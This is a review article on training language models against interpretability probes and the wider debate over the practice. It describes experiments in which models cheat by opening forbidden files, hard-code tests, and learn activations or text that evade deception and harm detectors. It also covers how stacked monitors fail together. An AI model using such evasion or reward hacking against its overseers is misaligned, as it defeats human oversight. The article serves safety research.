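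A uniform shift doesn't work against an updated probe. Suppose harmful answers score 2 and harmless ones −2, with the boundary at 0. Lowering every score by 3 gives −1 and −5, so a frozen probe classifies both as harmless. Refitting the probe to the shifted activations moves the boundary to about −3, and the harmful answers are again about 2 above it. Lowering this loss requires the activations on the model's own answers to become more like those on harmless text, and one way to do that is to write harmless text. Discarding the probe and fitting a new one after each step gave broadly similar results, so the important factor was that the boundary followed the activations.

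The refitted probes detected harmfulness about as well after training as before, which agrees with an earlier result on toxicity that Libon and colleagues cite. These AUROC values are somewhat inflated because each comes from the layer that did best on the held-out examples. They are also just as high after training with frozen probes, which left most of the harmful behavior in place, so a high refitted AUROC is not evidence that the training worked.

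The harmless answers were often poor. Explicit refusals made up at most 1 percent of responses in the selected models trained with updated probes. Many responses changed the subject instead. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, described as a "bomb dish". A large share of responses, particularly from Mistral, were repetitive or broken text. The loss penalizes only certain activations, so any text that avoids them can satisfy it.

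The honesty experiment went more smoothly. Libon and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, against updated probes for dishonesty at layers 20 to 35. On MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, the share of honest responses rose from 47 percent to 63 percent with a linear probe, 70 percent with 16 nonlinear probes and 75 percent with 16 linear ones. The answers stayed coherent, and the model's scores on general benchmarks held up.

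On answers from models that had been told to lie, refitted probes separated honest from dishonest text with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training. On MASK, where the behavior improved, refitted probes reached only 0.69 to 0.72. Training did little damage there, since probes on the original model had reached only 0.73, but this also means the developer had no good detector for MASK before training.

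The improvement in harmlessness was also fragile. Further fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations raised the harm score of one trained Llama model from 0.09 to 0.83, while the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its usual safety training, stayed at about 0.12. A developer who uses this method would therefore still need a working harmfulness detector after any later training.

### Cheating on a number puzzle

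The experiments by Libon and colleagues do not show what happened to the original probe's ability to rank answers. Fel and colleagues measured this, first for cheating. They trained Qwen3.5-9B with reinforcement learning on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave only an interval containing the target. A file named target.txt held the exact number, but the instructions prohibited opening it. The model could also earn full reward honestly by learning that the target was always the lowest number in the interval.

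The detector was either a logistic probe or a difference of means at layer 19. Each attempt's score s was its highest readout over all tokens, rescaled relative to the other 31 attempts at the same puzzle. The model then received the reward

r′ = r − λs,

where r is the reward for solving the puzzle and λ was at most 0.4. Fel and colleagues compared all three arrangements, using a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B, as the frozen scorer in this experiment.

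Without a penalty, the share of attempts that opened the forbidden file rose from about 15 to 100 percent within ten updates, and honest solutions disappeared. A penalty along a random direction made no difference. Discarding the cheating attempts before each update worked in only one of three runs. Every version of the detector penalty nearly eliminated cheating, with 96 to 98 percent of puzzles solved honestly by the end. On chess puzzles that the models had not trained on, those trained with the detector penalty opened a forbidden file containing the best move in at most 0.4 percent of attempts, compared with 30 percent for the original model.

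In chess, models trained with the frozen scorer solved 71 percent of the puzzles honestly, compared with 48 to 60 percent for models trained on scores from their own activations. The original detector's accuracy depended most on whether gradients passed through the score. Fel and colleagues ran a fixed set of attempts by the original model through each trained model and measured the detector's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on forbidden file calls and its accuracy on permitted ones, where 0.5 is chance.

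| Arrangement | Original detector | Refitted linear detector |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.98 | – |
| Gradient through the score | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Reward or frozen scorer | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |

Unlike AUROC, balanced accuracy depends on the detector's threshold, so the drop to 0.57 could come from scores shifting across an old threshold, from worse ranking, or from both. The loss of about 0.1 in the other arrangements shows that keeping gradients from passing through the score doesn't fully protect the detector.

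### The same probe as a loss and as a reward

The harmfulness experiments use AUROC, so a uniform shift can't explain their results. Fel and colleagues reused Libon and colleagues' two models, training prompts and penalty for departing from the original predictions. They trained for 50 updates in most runs. They tested the original probe on 1,000 labeled answers.

Training with gradients through the probe lowered the original detector's AUROC from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64, whether the training probe was frozen or updated. When the same probe served only as a reward, the original detector kept an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86. Training without any harm penalty left the AUROC at 0.87, so the reward did very little damage beyond ordinary fine-tuning. A refitted linear probe reached 0.84 to 0.86 even in the runs where the original detector had failed.

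The hinge loss can damage ranking because it stops lowering scores once they reach −1. In the earlier example, harmful answers score 2 and harmless ones −2. If training lowers each score only as far as the loss requires, harmful answers end at −1 and harmless ones stay at −2, so the gap shrinks from 4 to 1. Noise that was small compared with the original gap now causes many errors. In a real model, part of the change is uniform across answers, as the experiments with frozen probes show, and part of it narrows the gap.

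To isolate the gradient's effect, Fel and colleagues started with a loss that scored text on the frozen copy and affected the trained model only through its word probabilities. They then added the original probe's hinge loss on the trained model's own activations. This lowered the original probe's AUROC by 0.15 on Mistral, to 0.67, and by 0.10 on Llama, to 0.74. Since the first loss stayed in place, this is the best evidence that the gradient through the activations causes the damage.

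The reward arrangements also reduced harm further, but made the models somewhat less useful. For each method, the table shows the version with the lowest harm score among those that kept 95 percent of the model's general abilities and answered at least 80 percent of safe prompts. Some of those prompts sound dangerous, such as questions about how to kill a computer process. The harm scores come from different prompts than those in the previous table. Each cell gives Mistral first and Llama second.

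| Training | Harm score | Safe prompts answered | Original probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70, 0.71 | 98%, 98% | 0.87, 0.87 |
| Gradient through an updated probe | 0.16, 0.19 | 98%, 90% | 0.64, 0.52 |
| Reward from a frozen copy | 0.01, 0.01 | 80%, 86% | 0.84, 0.85 |

The frozen-copy reward used a difference of means, so the original probe in the last column was not used directly in that training. Using the same probe as the reward is therefore the fairer comparison, and the result is nearly as good. Training on preferences from a judge that rated only the text also left the original probe at 0.86 to 0.87, but it reduced harm less.

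Each of these configurations had only one training run, but the pattern held across a wide range of penalty strengths. The original probe ended between 0.52 and 0.74 when gradients passed through the score, and between 0.81 and 0.86 with the frozen copy. The pattern also matches the Countdown result, which averages three runs on a different model and task.

A developer can't avoid the damage by using an original probe from another layer. The gradient from layer 19 passes through every block below it, and the original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 upward.

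Longer training made the original detector perform worse than chance. After 400 updates on Mistral with gradients through the probe, its AUROC was 0.30, so it scored the harmful answer below the harmless one in 70 percent of pairs. Refitted linear probes still reached 0.83 to 0.87. Reversing the old detector's sign would give an AUROC of 0.70, but knowing to do so would require fresh labels. The hinge loss doesn't explain the reversal, since it does not reward pushing harmful answers below harmless ones.

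In that run, activations had also grown much longer than in the original model. To keep extreme values from dominating, the training software excluded any token whose activation was more than twice the original median length. Activations that grew past this limit were therefore not penalized, and the loss could be low partly because it left out those tokens. The original probe's score of 0.30 for the long training run also covers only tokens below the limit, so it may not describe all of the model's activations.

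### A direction can turn while its detector survives

Rotation alone may not explain why the detectors failed. In the Mistral run mentioned earlier, which used the frozen-copy reward, the difference of means for harmfulness turned by about 50 degrees and the original probe still worked. With gradients through the probe, the difference of means turned by up to 62 degrees on Mistral and 58 degrees on Llama.

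An angle can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't measure how much of the old difference remains. Suppose the difference between the class means is (1, 0) and the detector reads the first coordinate. After training, the difference might be (1, 1.2) or (0.2, 0.24), both of which are turned by about 50 degrees. In the first case, the old gap of 1 is intact, and training has added a new difference that the detector doesn't read. In the second, the gap that the detector reads has shrunk by four fifths.

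The spread of the readouts matters as well. If the readouts in both classes are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the AUROC of a detector with weights w is

AUROC = Φ(w·Δ / (√2 σ)),

where Δ is the difference between the class means and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.87 then corresponds to a gap of 1.6σ between the average readouts. An AUROC of 0.84 corresponds to 1.4σ, so a rotation of 50 degrees cost the detector only about an eighth of its separation. At an AUROC of 0.61, the gap is 0.4σ, a loss of three quarters after a rotation that wasn't much larger.

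Refitting a probe can also rotate its weights. In the Countdown experiment, the cosine between old and new probe weights was 0.53 (about 58 degrees) with gradients through the score and 0.65 to 0.75 (about 41 to 49 degrees) without them. The most damaging arrangement produced the largest rotation, but the detectors that kept most of their accuracy also rotated substantially. In the experiments by Libon and colleagues, updated probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees. That is strong evidence that the best detector had changed, but only a test of the original probe could show how well it still worked.

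### How the two sets of results fit together

Libon and colleagues conclude that training against probes can preserve monitoring, while Fel and colleagues find that much the same training ruins the original detector. The two findings are compatible because they concern different detectors. Libon and colleagues refitted their probes after training and got an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness. Fel and colleagues got 0.84 to 0.86 with refitted probes, but they also tested the original probe, which had fallen to around 0.6. Of the five monitoring levels, both groups found that monitoring worked at the second, and Fel and colleagues found that it failed at the first.

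They also agree about frozen probes as a training signal. When Fel and colleagues trained through a frozen probe, the harm score stalled at 0.53 to 0.62. The two groups don't seem to have a public dispute. Fel and colleagues present their experiments as building on the earlier ones and thank Lena Libon for comments on the manuscript.

For a developer, the difference depends on whether someone refits the detector. Refitting takes little work here, because the developer can reuse the same labeled texts. But the old detector's scores don't show that it needs replacing, because they are low on harmful answers, as they would be on the harmless answers of a model that had really improved. Updating the probe during training doesn't help the version deployed beforehand, which also failed in the runs with updated probes.

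Both studies tested their detectors mainly on text that existed before training, so even a refitted probe might miss harm that the trained model expresses in a new way. This is especially concerning when the model is trained on the detector's score.

### Evasion through the text

Using the score only as a reward removes the direct pressure on the activations and leaves all of the pressure on the text. In the frozen-copy runs, Fel and colleagues continued training Mistral for 400 updates and Llama for 1,000. The original probe still had an AUROC of 0.85 and 0.86, and harm scores stayed at 0.01. But answers to harmful prompts had grown into long moral lectures or chains of refusal phrases that ran to the length limit, and the models answered only 40 and 58 percent of the safe prompts. The detector was still accurate about harm, but useless answers can get a very low harmfulness score because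 it doesn't measure usefulness.

The text a model writes can also hide a behavior from a detector. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) trained models on coding tasks that allowed cheating by hard-coding the answers to tests, and penalized the models based on the output of a deception probe. Some models stayed honest. Some cheated, but their activations no longer triggered the probe. Others cheated and wrote text that got past the probe, typically by including a justification for the cheating.

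Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the changed activations to the drift that reinforcement learning causes with or without a penalty. The penalty encouraged only evasive text, and they show that theory predicts this for this kind of training. Under the reward arrangement, the formula for ∇J has no term that would lower the score of unchanged text, so training does not directly reward changes to the activations. Drift can still weaken the detector, and may account for some of the drop from 0.98 to about 0.9 in the reward-only Countdown runs.

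They also found that the outcome depended on the strength of the detector penalty and of the regularization that keeps the model close to its original behavior. When both were high enough, training could produce honest models. This is consistent with the harmfulness experiments, where Fel and colleagues conclude that even a frozen scorer needs a limit on how far the text can change. Without that limit, training keeps lowering the score after the harmful answers have gone, and it can only do so by changing the quality of everything else the model writes.

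## The argument over training with interpretability tools

Some AI safety researchers object to any use of interpretability tools in training because they expect it to teach models to evade the tools, which would leave developers without a way to check for hidden misbehavior. The objection is mainly about training on a detector's score. Preventative steering uses the detector's direction but leaves its score out of the loss, so it is unclear whether the objection applies to it.

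### The case for a prohibition

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the argument in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He wrote that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability," because training against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces better thoughts and partly produces bad thoughts that are harder to detect.

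In 2025 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, turned the argument into a rule and called the practice it forbids "the most forbidden technique". Under his rule, a developer may train on a model's final output, but never on how the model arrived at it or on the findings of a tool that analyzes that process, because the developer needs the tool to detect misbehavior.

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

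1. Training against a signal favors whatever lowers the signal.
2. Hiding a trait can lower the signal, and so can losing the trait.
3. Without the signal, the developer can't tell which of these happened.
4. Developers should therefore keep the signal out of training and use it only for auditing.

Researchers often call this using interpretability as a test set, after the data that developers hold back from training to measure a model fairly. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, calls it the strongest concern about such training but opposes a general ban.

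### Whether preventative steering falls under it

Nanda counts adding a steering vector or ablating a direction as using a model's internals in training. Mowshowitz's rule is harder to apply, because preventative steering depends on an interpretability tool, which the rule forbids, but computes the loss only from the model's predictions, which the rule allows. A clearer test, from the first premise, is whether training rewards a lower readout.

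If the loss includes a detector's score and two models predict the training text equally well, the one with the lower readout has the lower loss, whatever the reason for its low readout. Under preventative steering, two models that predict equally well with the vector added have the same loss, even if their readouts differ. The loss doesn't directly reward a lower readout, so the first premise doesn't apply as stated.

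But the weights still adapt to the added vector, which can make the detector less reliable in two ways. The learned offset can lower the readout while the trait persists. The remaining malice may also be mostly of a kind the vector doesn't capture, so the old detector would miss it even though training never rewarded hiding it.

This damage is more predictable than evasion. The developer knows the direction of the offset in advance, and in the experiments the offset stopped growing once the weights had adjusted. Longer training through a probe, by contrast, left the original detector performing worse than chance.

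The other interventions differ in how well the first premise fits them:

| Intervention | Does lowering the readout lower the loss? | How the original detector can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Preventative steering | No | The weights learn an offset |
| Ablation or erasure | No, because the intervention removes the signal anyway | The concept returns in an encoding that the detector doesn't read |
| Reliance penalty | Only if the penalty multiplies by the readout | The encoder shrinks or drops the concept |
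| Detector score as a reward | Yes, through changes to the text | The model writes text that gets past the detector |
| Gradient through the detector's score | Yes, directly | The same text produces different activations |

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, proposes a related test of whether the training signal changes the same part of the system that the tool reads. For language models it generally does, and Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz that training them this way is almost certainly a bad idea.

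Byrnes thinks the human brain is an exception. A person can feel bad on learning that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must respond to beliefs as well as to sights and sounds, which in effect means it reads the brain's internal states. In his simplified model, one part of the brain stores beliefs and another stores desires, which score each thought or plan. Rewards update the desires, while prediction errors update the beliefs, so no gradient from the reward makes the beliefs harder to read.

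He later added a correction. Suppose the system already has two deceptive plans, and only one sets off the detector. The reward won't create the undetected plan, but if the system happens to try it, the reward will make it more likely to try it again. Rewarding partial versions of the plan could also lead the system to it gradually. Scoring text on a frozen copy of a language model has the same weakness, since it protects the detector's input but still favors text that the detector misses.

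Preventative steering creates no feedback loop by Byrnes's test, because the readout is never part of the loss. However, a developer who uses the readout to decide how to steer creates a feedback loop outside the training run.

### Choosing the steering strength by the readout

A developer might train several models with different steering strengths and keep the one with the lowest evil readout. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, Matt MacDermott (2025) argues that this kind of selection is much safer than training on a detector. He imagines a list of training methods, 10 percent of which produce an aligned model (one that does what its developers intend), and a test that passes 90 percent of the aligned models and 10 percent of the misaligned ones.

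Out of 1,000 models, 100 would be aligned, and 90 of those would pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 would also pass, so half of the models that pass would be aligned. If the developer instead put the test in the loss, and the test were easy to get around, almost every model would learn to pass it. Passing would then be no evidence of alignment, and the share of aligned models would stay at 10 percent.

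MacDermott compares this to looking for a French speaker. Asking strangers to translate a phrase until one can is likely to find a French speaker, but a poster offering a million pounds for the translation would mostly attract people who look it up.

Selection helps less when the test is weak. If 1 percent of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, about 2 percent of the models that pass will be aligned.

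MacDermott's argument depends on good models passing the test more often than bad ones. This may not hold for the readout after preventative steering, because the learned offset lowers the readout whether or not the model has lost the trait. Suppose half of the steered models have lost the trait, and the readout is low in 90 percent of those that lost it and 90 percent of those that kept it. A model chosen for its low readout then has a 50 percent chance of having lost the trait, the same as for a model chosen at random.

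Choosing the steering strength by the detector's readout would also favor high strengths, which can prevent the model from learning other things in the data. Choosing among a few strengths optimizes against the detector far less than including its score in the loss does, but it would be safer to choose by a judge's ratings of the models' responses.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, warns against assuming that developers can cleanly separate training measures from validation measures. An ordinary training objective already contains many things that correlate with alignment. With steering, for example, a loss computed only from predictions can still change the detector's readings.

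### Whether a model hides a trait or loses it

The second premise claims only that hiding is possible, and it has happened in experiments with written reasoning. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026), a survey of the arguments, cites an OpenAI experiment in which Baker and colleagues trained a model on coding tasks and penalized it when its reasoning revealed that it was cheating. The model learned to cheat without making this obvious in its reasoning.

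Nanda argues that training usually finds the easiest solution, so the outcome depends on what else the model could learn. Suppose giving up a trait raises the loss on the training data by 0.3, while hiding it from the detector raises it by 0.5. A strong enough penalty on detection then makes the model lose the trait. If giving up the trait raised the loss by 0.8 instead, training would favor hiding it. The detector can therefore be useful even if some forms of evasion would work, as long as they raise the loss more than giving up the trait does. Nanda sees some support for this in concept ablation fine-tuning, where the model could learn to write insecure code without becoming broadly misaligned.

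The same argument may explain Baker and colleagues' result. The monitor saw the model's reasoning but not its actions, so the model could avoid detection just by leaving its cheating out of its reasoning. The survey also describes an Anthropic experiment that trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to hide backdoors in code. When a monitor checked only the code or only the reasoning, the model used its reasoning to get past it, but when monitors checked both, its reasoning no longer helped it succeed without triggering the reasoning monitor.

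Evasion is more likely when the task rewards exactly what the detector looks for. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026) discusses an experiment by Gupta and Jenner, who rewarded a model for producing harmful text that a probe missed. Behaving well could not earn the reward, so training favored evasion. About 30 percent of the effect remained when the original and trained models processed identical text, so the activations had changed in a way that helped evasion, even though no gradient had passed through the probe. Using a detector's score only as a reward is safer in other experiments, but it may not be when good behavior cannot earn the reward.

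The detector's quality also matters, because a model can evade a detector of something that merely tends to accompany misbehavior by changing that signal and still misbehaving. If the detector instead picks up information the model needs in order to misbehave, hiding that information also makes the misbehavior harder.

The survey cites an experiment by the research group FAR, which used lie detectors to label data for preference training. When the detectors caught less than about 70 percent of lies, models trained by reinforcement learning learned to evade them and lied more than 85 percent of the time. When the detectors caught more than about 80 percent, the models lied less than 25 percent of the time. Keeping the model close to an honest original also helped. These thresholds come from one dataset and may not apply elsewhere.

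Byrnes would accept training language models on internal signals if researchers understood a model well enough to detect every bad thought it could have, but he considers this unlikely. Persona vectors fall well short of that standard, since models can learn malice that the evil vector doesn't capture.

### Whether other checks could replace the signal

The third premise is weakest for traits that are easy to see in a model's output. In most experiments so far, researchers could use a judge's ratings or hidden tests to tell whether a model had lost a trait. A developer worried about sycophancy can do the same even if the sycophancy vector no longer detects it.

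Such tests are less reliable for a model that is trying to deceive its developers. Yudkowsky argued in the same list that an AI aware of its situation could choose its visible outputs to mislead them, including about how aware it was. Evidence from inside the model could then be essential, and losing it would do the most harm in this situation.

Nanda doubts that developers have much to lose yet. He doesn't know of a lie detector he trusts, and he considers the interpretability work in Anthropic's system cards, the reports published with new models, to be experimental and not needed for the reports' conclusions. This is a reason to worry less about current detectors, but it doesn't show that the better ones researchers hope to build would still work after such training.

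Nanda also objects that critics hold interpretability to a stricter standard than other training signals. All training optimizes some proxy for the behavior the developer wants. Developers routinely train on behavior, while many researchers object to training on a model's written reasoning or internals. He thinks experiments should settle which signals are safe to use. Internals might also help specify goals that behavior can't, such as acting for the right reasons and not just because someone is watching.

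In a comment on the post, Bronson Schoen replied that the difference is what a developer can still check afterwards. A developer who trains on behavior can still examine the model's written reasoning and then its internals, but one who trains directly on the internals may have nothing deeper to examine. Bad behavior could then disappear because the model improved or because its internals now hide the problem.

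Nanda answered that a model's internals can be checked in many separate ways. When a linear probe fails, a nonlinear probe or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations) might still work. Detectors for other concepts might also keep working. These extra checks help less if the tools tend to fail together, and few experiments have tested whether they do.

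Nanda's open questions included whether a developer could fit a new probe after training against a frozen one, and how much removing the gradient through the probe would help. The harmfulness experiments give partial answers, suggesting that a new probe can work and that removing the gradient does much to protect the original one.

He expected that regularly updating the probe would make the intervention more effective but also produce representations that are hard to probe. Only the first effect appeared in the harmfulness experiments, although frequent erasure in a small network did produce an encoding that linear probes missed. Neither result shows what would happen in a large model trained for much longer.

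### Goodfire's program of intentional design

Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, wants developers to routinely use them in training models. In *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026), Goodfire co-founder Tom McGrath proposes using interpretability to examine what a model would learn from each training example and then choosing which parts to keep. For instance, math answers written in pirate speech teach a model both math and pirate speech, and a developer might want only the math.

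McGrath's simple version uses a sparse autoencoder. Let aᵢ(t) be the activity of latent i at token t, dᵢ its direction, and gₜ the gradient with respect to the activation. The latent's share of the update is the average over tokens of

aᵢ(t) (dᵢ · gₜ).

The developer can then use the latents' labels to see which parts of the update concern pirate speech. Another language model, guided by written principles, could eventually make these choices for every example.

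McGrath agrees that simply projecting the pirate directions out of the gradient fails, because the model learns the same behavior another way. He calls the alternative "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation is the procedure that computes the gradients), which means changing what the model learns without directly opposing the training signal. He names preventative steering and concept ablation fine-tuning among his inspirations. Preventative steering fits the principle fairly well because it supplies the trait the model needs to fit the data.

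His main evidence comes from training a model to hallucinate less. A probe on a frozen copy of the model supplied the reward. According to McGrath, the method kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning, and the probe could still detect hallucinations when applied to the trained model. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* adds that the reward also depended on a judge's ratings of whether the text was legible and on topic, to discourage text that merely got past the probe. The final system hallucinated 58 percent less often than the original model, but this figure combines the effect of training with that of probes that flagged errors while the system ran.

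This is encouraging evidence that a detector can still work after being used as a reward. Hallucination may be an easy case, though, because a model that doesn't know a fact can admit it. The probe was also not a held-out detector. *Don't Fight Backprop*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with McGrath and his colleague Dan Balsam, describes using a hallucination probe both to reward the model during training and to steer it at runtime.

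McGrath answers the test-set objection by proposing to train with one set of interpretability tools and test with another. He acknowledges that tools sharing assumptions about how models represent concepts may miss the same things.

Critics doubt that choosing among the parts of a gradient avoids the original problem. A commenter in *Goodfire and training on interpretability* (2026), a forum discussion of the essay, argues that this works only if the developer can identify and correctly interpret every part. Otherwise, the training pressure moves to whatever the tools don't explain. The failure of simple projection supports this argument, although it doesn't rule out better algorithms. Sparse autoencoders leave some of each activation unexplained, and the model could learn a trait through that remainder.

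### Use by frontier laboratories

Much of the criticism of Goodfire concerns who might use its methods. In the discussion under Nanda's post, one critic objected less to the research than to the prospect of Goodfire selling frontier AI companies help with training on model internals. The critic couldn't see how else investors expected to make more than $1.2 billion in future profits.

Nanda thought this would be a bad business plan because Goodfire would have only about five potential customers, and each could develop the methods itself. He guessed that companies fine-tuning open models would be more likely buyers. In July 2026 Goodfire announced a private beta of Silico, a training platform. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* reports that the announcement included a reproduction of the company's probe-based reward method.

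Nanda also expected frontier laboratories to avoid such training because their complicated training software would be hard to change. A commenter estimated that adding a probe's score to the reward would take a few days at most. Nanda agreed that this would be easier than backpropagating through a probe, but he still expected laboratories to avoid it unless the benefit was large. These are personal judgments, and this technical obstacle could disappear quickly if the method proved valuable.

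The discussion also raised reward models as a possible precedent for training on a probe's output. These models score a language model's responses during reinforcement learning, and many compute the score as a linear function of their final activations, much as a linear probe does. Developers have long trained on such scores without obvious harm to interpretability. But a reward model is usually a separate network that takes the text as input, so training on its score is closer to training on a probe of a frozen copy than to training on a probe of the model being trained.

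Schoen worries that laboratories will adopt any useful method until someone proves that it causes models to hide misbehavior. He thinks those who want to use a method should have to show that it does not. As an example, he says that Anthropic at first trained on models' written reasoning, and that OpenAI's deliberative alignment still does, without evidence that this avoids the problem. Deliberative alignment teaches a model to reason about safety rules, partly by training it on examples of such reasoning. In the original version, the judge used for reinforcement learning was not given the model's reasoning, so training did not directly reward reasoning that the judge would rate highly.

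Nanda replied that outside researchers could easily test whether a method causes hiding. He thinks it would be harder to persuade laboratories to care, because researchers would also have to show that the tool it damaged had been useful. Outsiders can test a published method on open models, but they can't tell whether a laboratory uses it on its own models. No frontier laboratory seems to have said publicly whether it trains its released models on internal signals.

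## Keeping some detectors out of training

Developers who train on some internal signals can still hold out other detectors for testing, as they would hold out a test set. A held-out detector is useful only if it keeps working when the detector used in training fails. Two detectors of the same trait usually have a lot in common, so a single change in the model can disable both.

### Degrees of independence

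Detectors can differ in five ways. Each row of the table adds one difference to those above it.

| Added difference | What the two detectors still share |
|---|---|
| Weights | Training examples, layer, method and model |
| Training examples | Layer, method and model |
| Layer | Method, model and every block up to the lower of the two layers |
| Detection method, such as a nonlinear probe instead of a difference of means | The activations of the trained model |
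| Model, when an unmodified model reads the text | The text |

In every row, the two detectors may also share the judge that labeled their examples, and with it the judge's mistakes.

Giving probes different weights does little by itself to keep them from failing together. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, fitted ten toxicity probes to separate sets of 500 responses. The average cosine between the probes' weights was only 0.25, and they argue that probes this different are less likely to fail together. But probes with very different weights can still produce nearly identical scores. Suppose every activation has two coordinates that are always equal, (a, a). Probes with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, yet they give every response the same score and make the same mistakes. Real activations have thousands of coordinates, many of them correlated,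 so probes fitted to different samples can spread their weights differently over the same signal.

Preventative steering creates a further problem for held-out linear detectors. Let v be the raw persona vector, μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ and μ₀ are the mean activations with and without the trait. Suppose training leaves every activation shifted by −kv. For a linear detector with weights w, the average scores with and without the trait differ by w·v. The shift lowers all of the detector's scores by k(w·v), or k times that gap. This is true for any w, so every linear detector at that layer, including the held-out ones, shifts by the same fraction of its own gap.

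With k = 0.5 and a threshold halfway between the two averages, the average malicious response falls on the threshold, so the detector misses roughly half of the malicious responses. A new threshold would fix this. The calculation assumes a uniform offset along v, and nobody seems to have measured the shift in held-out probes.

A commenter on *No, detached linear probes won't save us* describes a more extreme shared failure, in which everything the model's blocks write to the residual stream is multiplied by an invertible matrix and every block undoes the multiplication when it reads from the stream. The model's outputs stay the same, but its concept directions change at every layer, so all of the original linear detectors could fail at once. There is no particular reason to expect ordinary training to produce such a change, but a developer couldn't rule it out from the outputs.

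Reading from a different layer may not help either. In Fel and colleagues' harmfulness experiments, training through a probe at one layer also weakened the original probes at many other layers.

### When two detectors miss the same cases

Suppose two detectors each miss 10 percent of malicious responses, and the developer investigates any response that either one flags. How many responses escape both depends on how strongly their errors correlate. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) measures this with φ, the correlation between two monitors' right and wrong outcomes. If both miss a share m of cases, the share that escapes both is

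m² + φm(1 − m).

For 1,000 malicious responses and m = 0.1, this gives:

| Errors | φ | Responses that escape both | Chance that the second detector misses what the first missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 10 | 10% |
| Partly correlated | 0.5 | 55 | 55% |
| Fully correlated | 1 | 100 | 100% |

A second detector adds nothing if its errors are fully correlated with those of the first. In the pilot for the study of approval monitors, when one monitor was tricked into approving fraudulent payments, the others that read the same document failed too. Combining monitors with different pretraining lineages may not help much. In *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, Jha (2026) found that doing so produced no measurable gain in detecting sabotaged code.

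A low φ before training doesn't guarantee few joint misses afterwards. Suppose the two detectors' errors are independent before training, and the offset from preventative steering then makes each detector miss half of the malicious responses. Even if the errors remain independent, 250 of the 1,000 responses now escape both detectors, compared with 10 before. The developer would have to measure joint misses on a model that has gone through the intervention.

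How a developer combines detectors also matters. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that read activations at every token and escalate possible problems to automated investigators. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, reviewer models then examine the reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript.

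These layers use different inputs, so they are more independent than two probes on the same activations. But if the later layers receive only what the first one escalates, they can't catch what it missed. If two detectors in series each miss 10 percent of malicious responses and their errors are independent, 190 of 1,000 malicious responses get through, because both detectors have to flag a response for it to be caught. This arrangement does reduce false alarms and the effort spent on investigation.

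### Held-out probes in the toxicity experiments

Wehner and Fritz tested held-out probes by training Gemma-3-1B, a small model without alignment training, to be less toxic. They asked it to respond to toxic comments from online discussions, and a separate text classifier labeled the responses. Each probe was a logistic regression on a response's average activation at layer 20. Besides the probes used in training, they fitted two held-out probes to different examples. After training, they fitted two new probes to the changed model's activations.

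In the first set of runs, the original model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 comments. A single probe, the average of ten probes, or the text classifier picked the least and the most toxic of the five. DPO then trained the model to prefer the least toxic response.

In the second set, they fine-tuned the model on 10,000 toxic comments, as a developer might who wants a model to learn from unfiltered text without becoming toxic. The loss was

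L = L_LM + λp,

where L_LM is the usual prediction loss and p is the probability of toxicity that a frozen probe assigns to the average activation. Gradients passed through the probe, and λ was 1. With ten probes, the training software cycled through them from batch to batch.

| Training | Toxic responses per 100 | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
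| Preference, text classifier | 11 | – | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Preference, one probe | 14 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Preference, ten probes | 15 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Supervised, no penalty | 38 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Supervised, one probe | 35 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Supervised, ten probes | 35 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The original model gave 22 or 23 toxic responses per 100. Preference training reduced this, and probes still detected toxicity well in the runs that used probes to choose the responses. Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO encourages the model to keep the features that separate preferred from rejected responses. A simpler explanation for why the training probes still worked is that they scored the original model's responses once, before training. Changing the activations could not lower those scores, just as it could not lower a reward from a frozen copy.

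Neither explanation fully accounts for the poor result with the text classifier, which did not put direct pressure on activations either. The result was poor possibly because this classifier also labeled the test responses. After the model was trained against it, a larger share of the few responses it still labeled toxic may have been mislabeled, and a good probe would disagree with those labels. This also makes the 11 percent toxicity rate hard to compare with the other rates, because only that model was trained against the classifier used to measure its toxicity.

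In the supervised runs, the penalty hardly changed behavior. Toxicity was 40 percent without a penalty and ranged from 32 to 42 percent across three ways of combining ten probes. Making the penalty up to 1,000 times stronger didn't help consistently. This weak effect may explain why the training probes lost so little accuracy, whereas training through a probe ruined the original detector in Fel and colleagues' experiments. Wehner and Fritz think the penalty mostly lowered all the scores together, which would leave their ranking intact.

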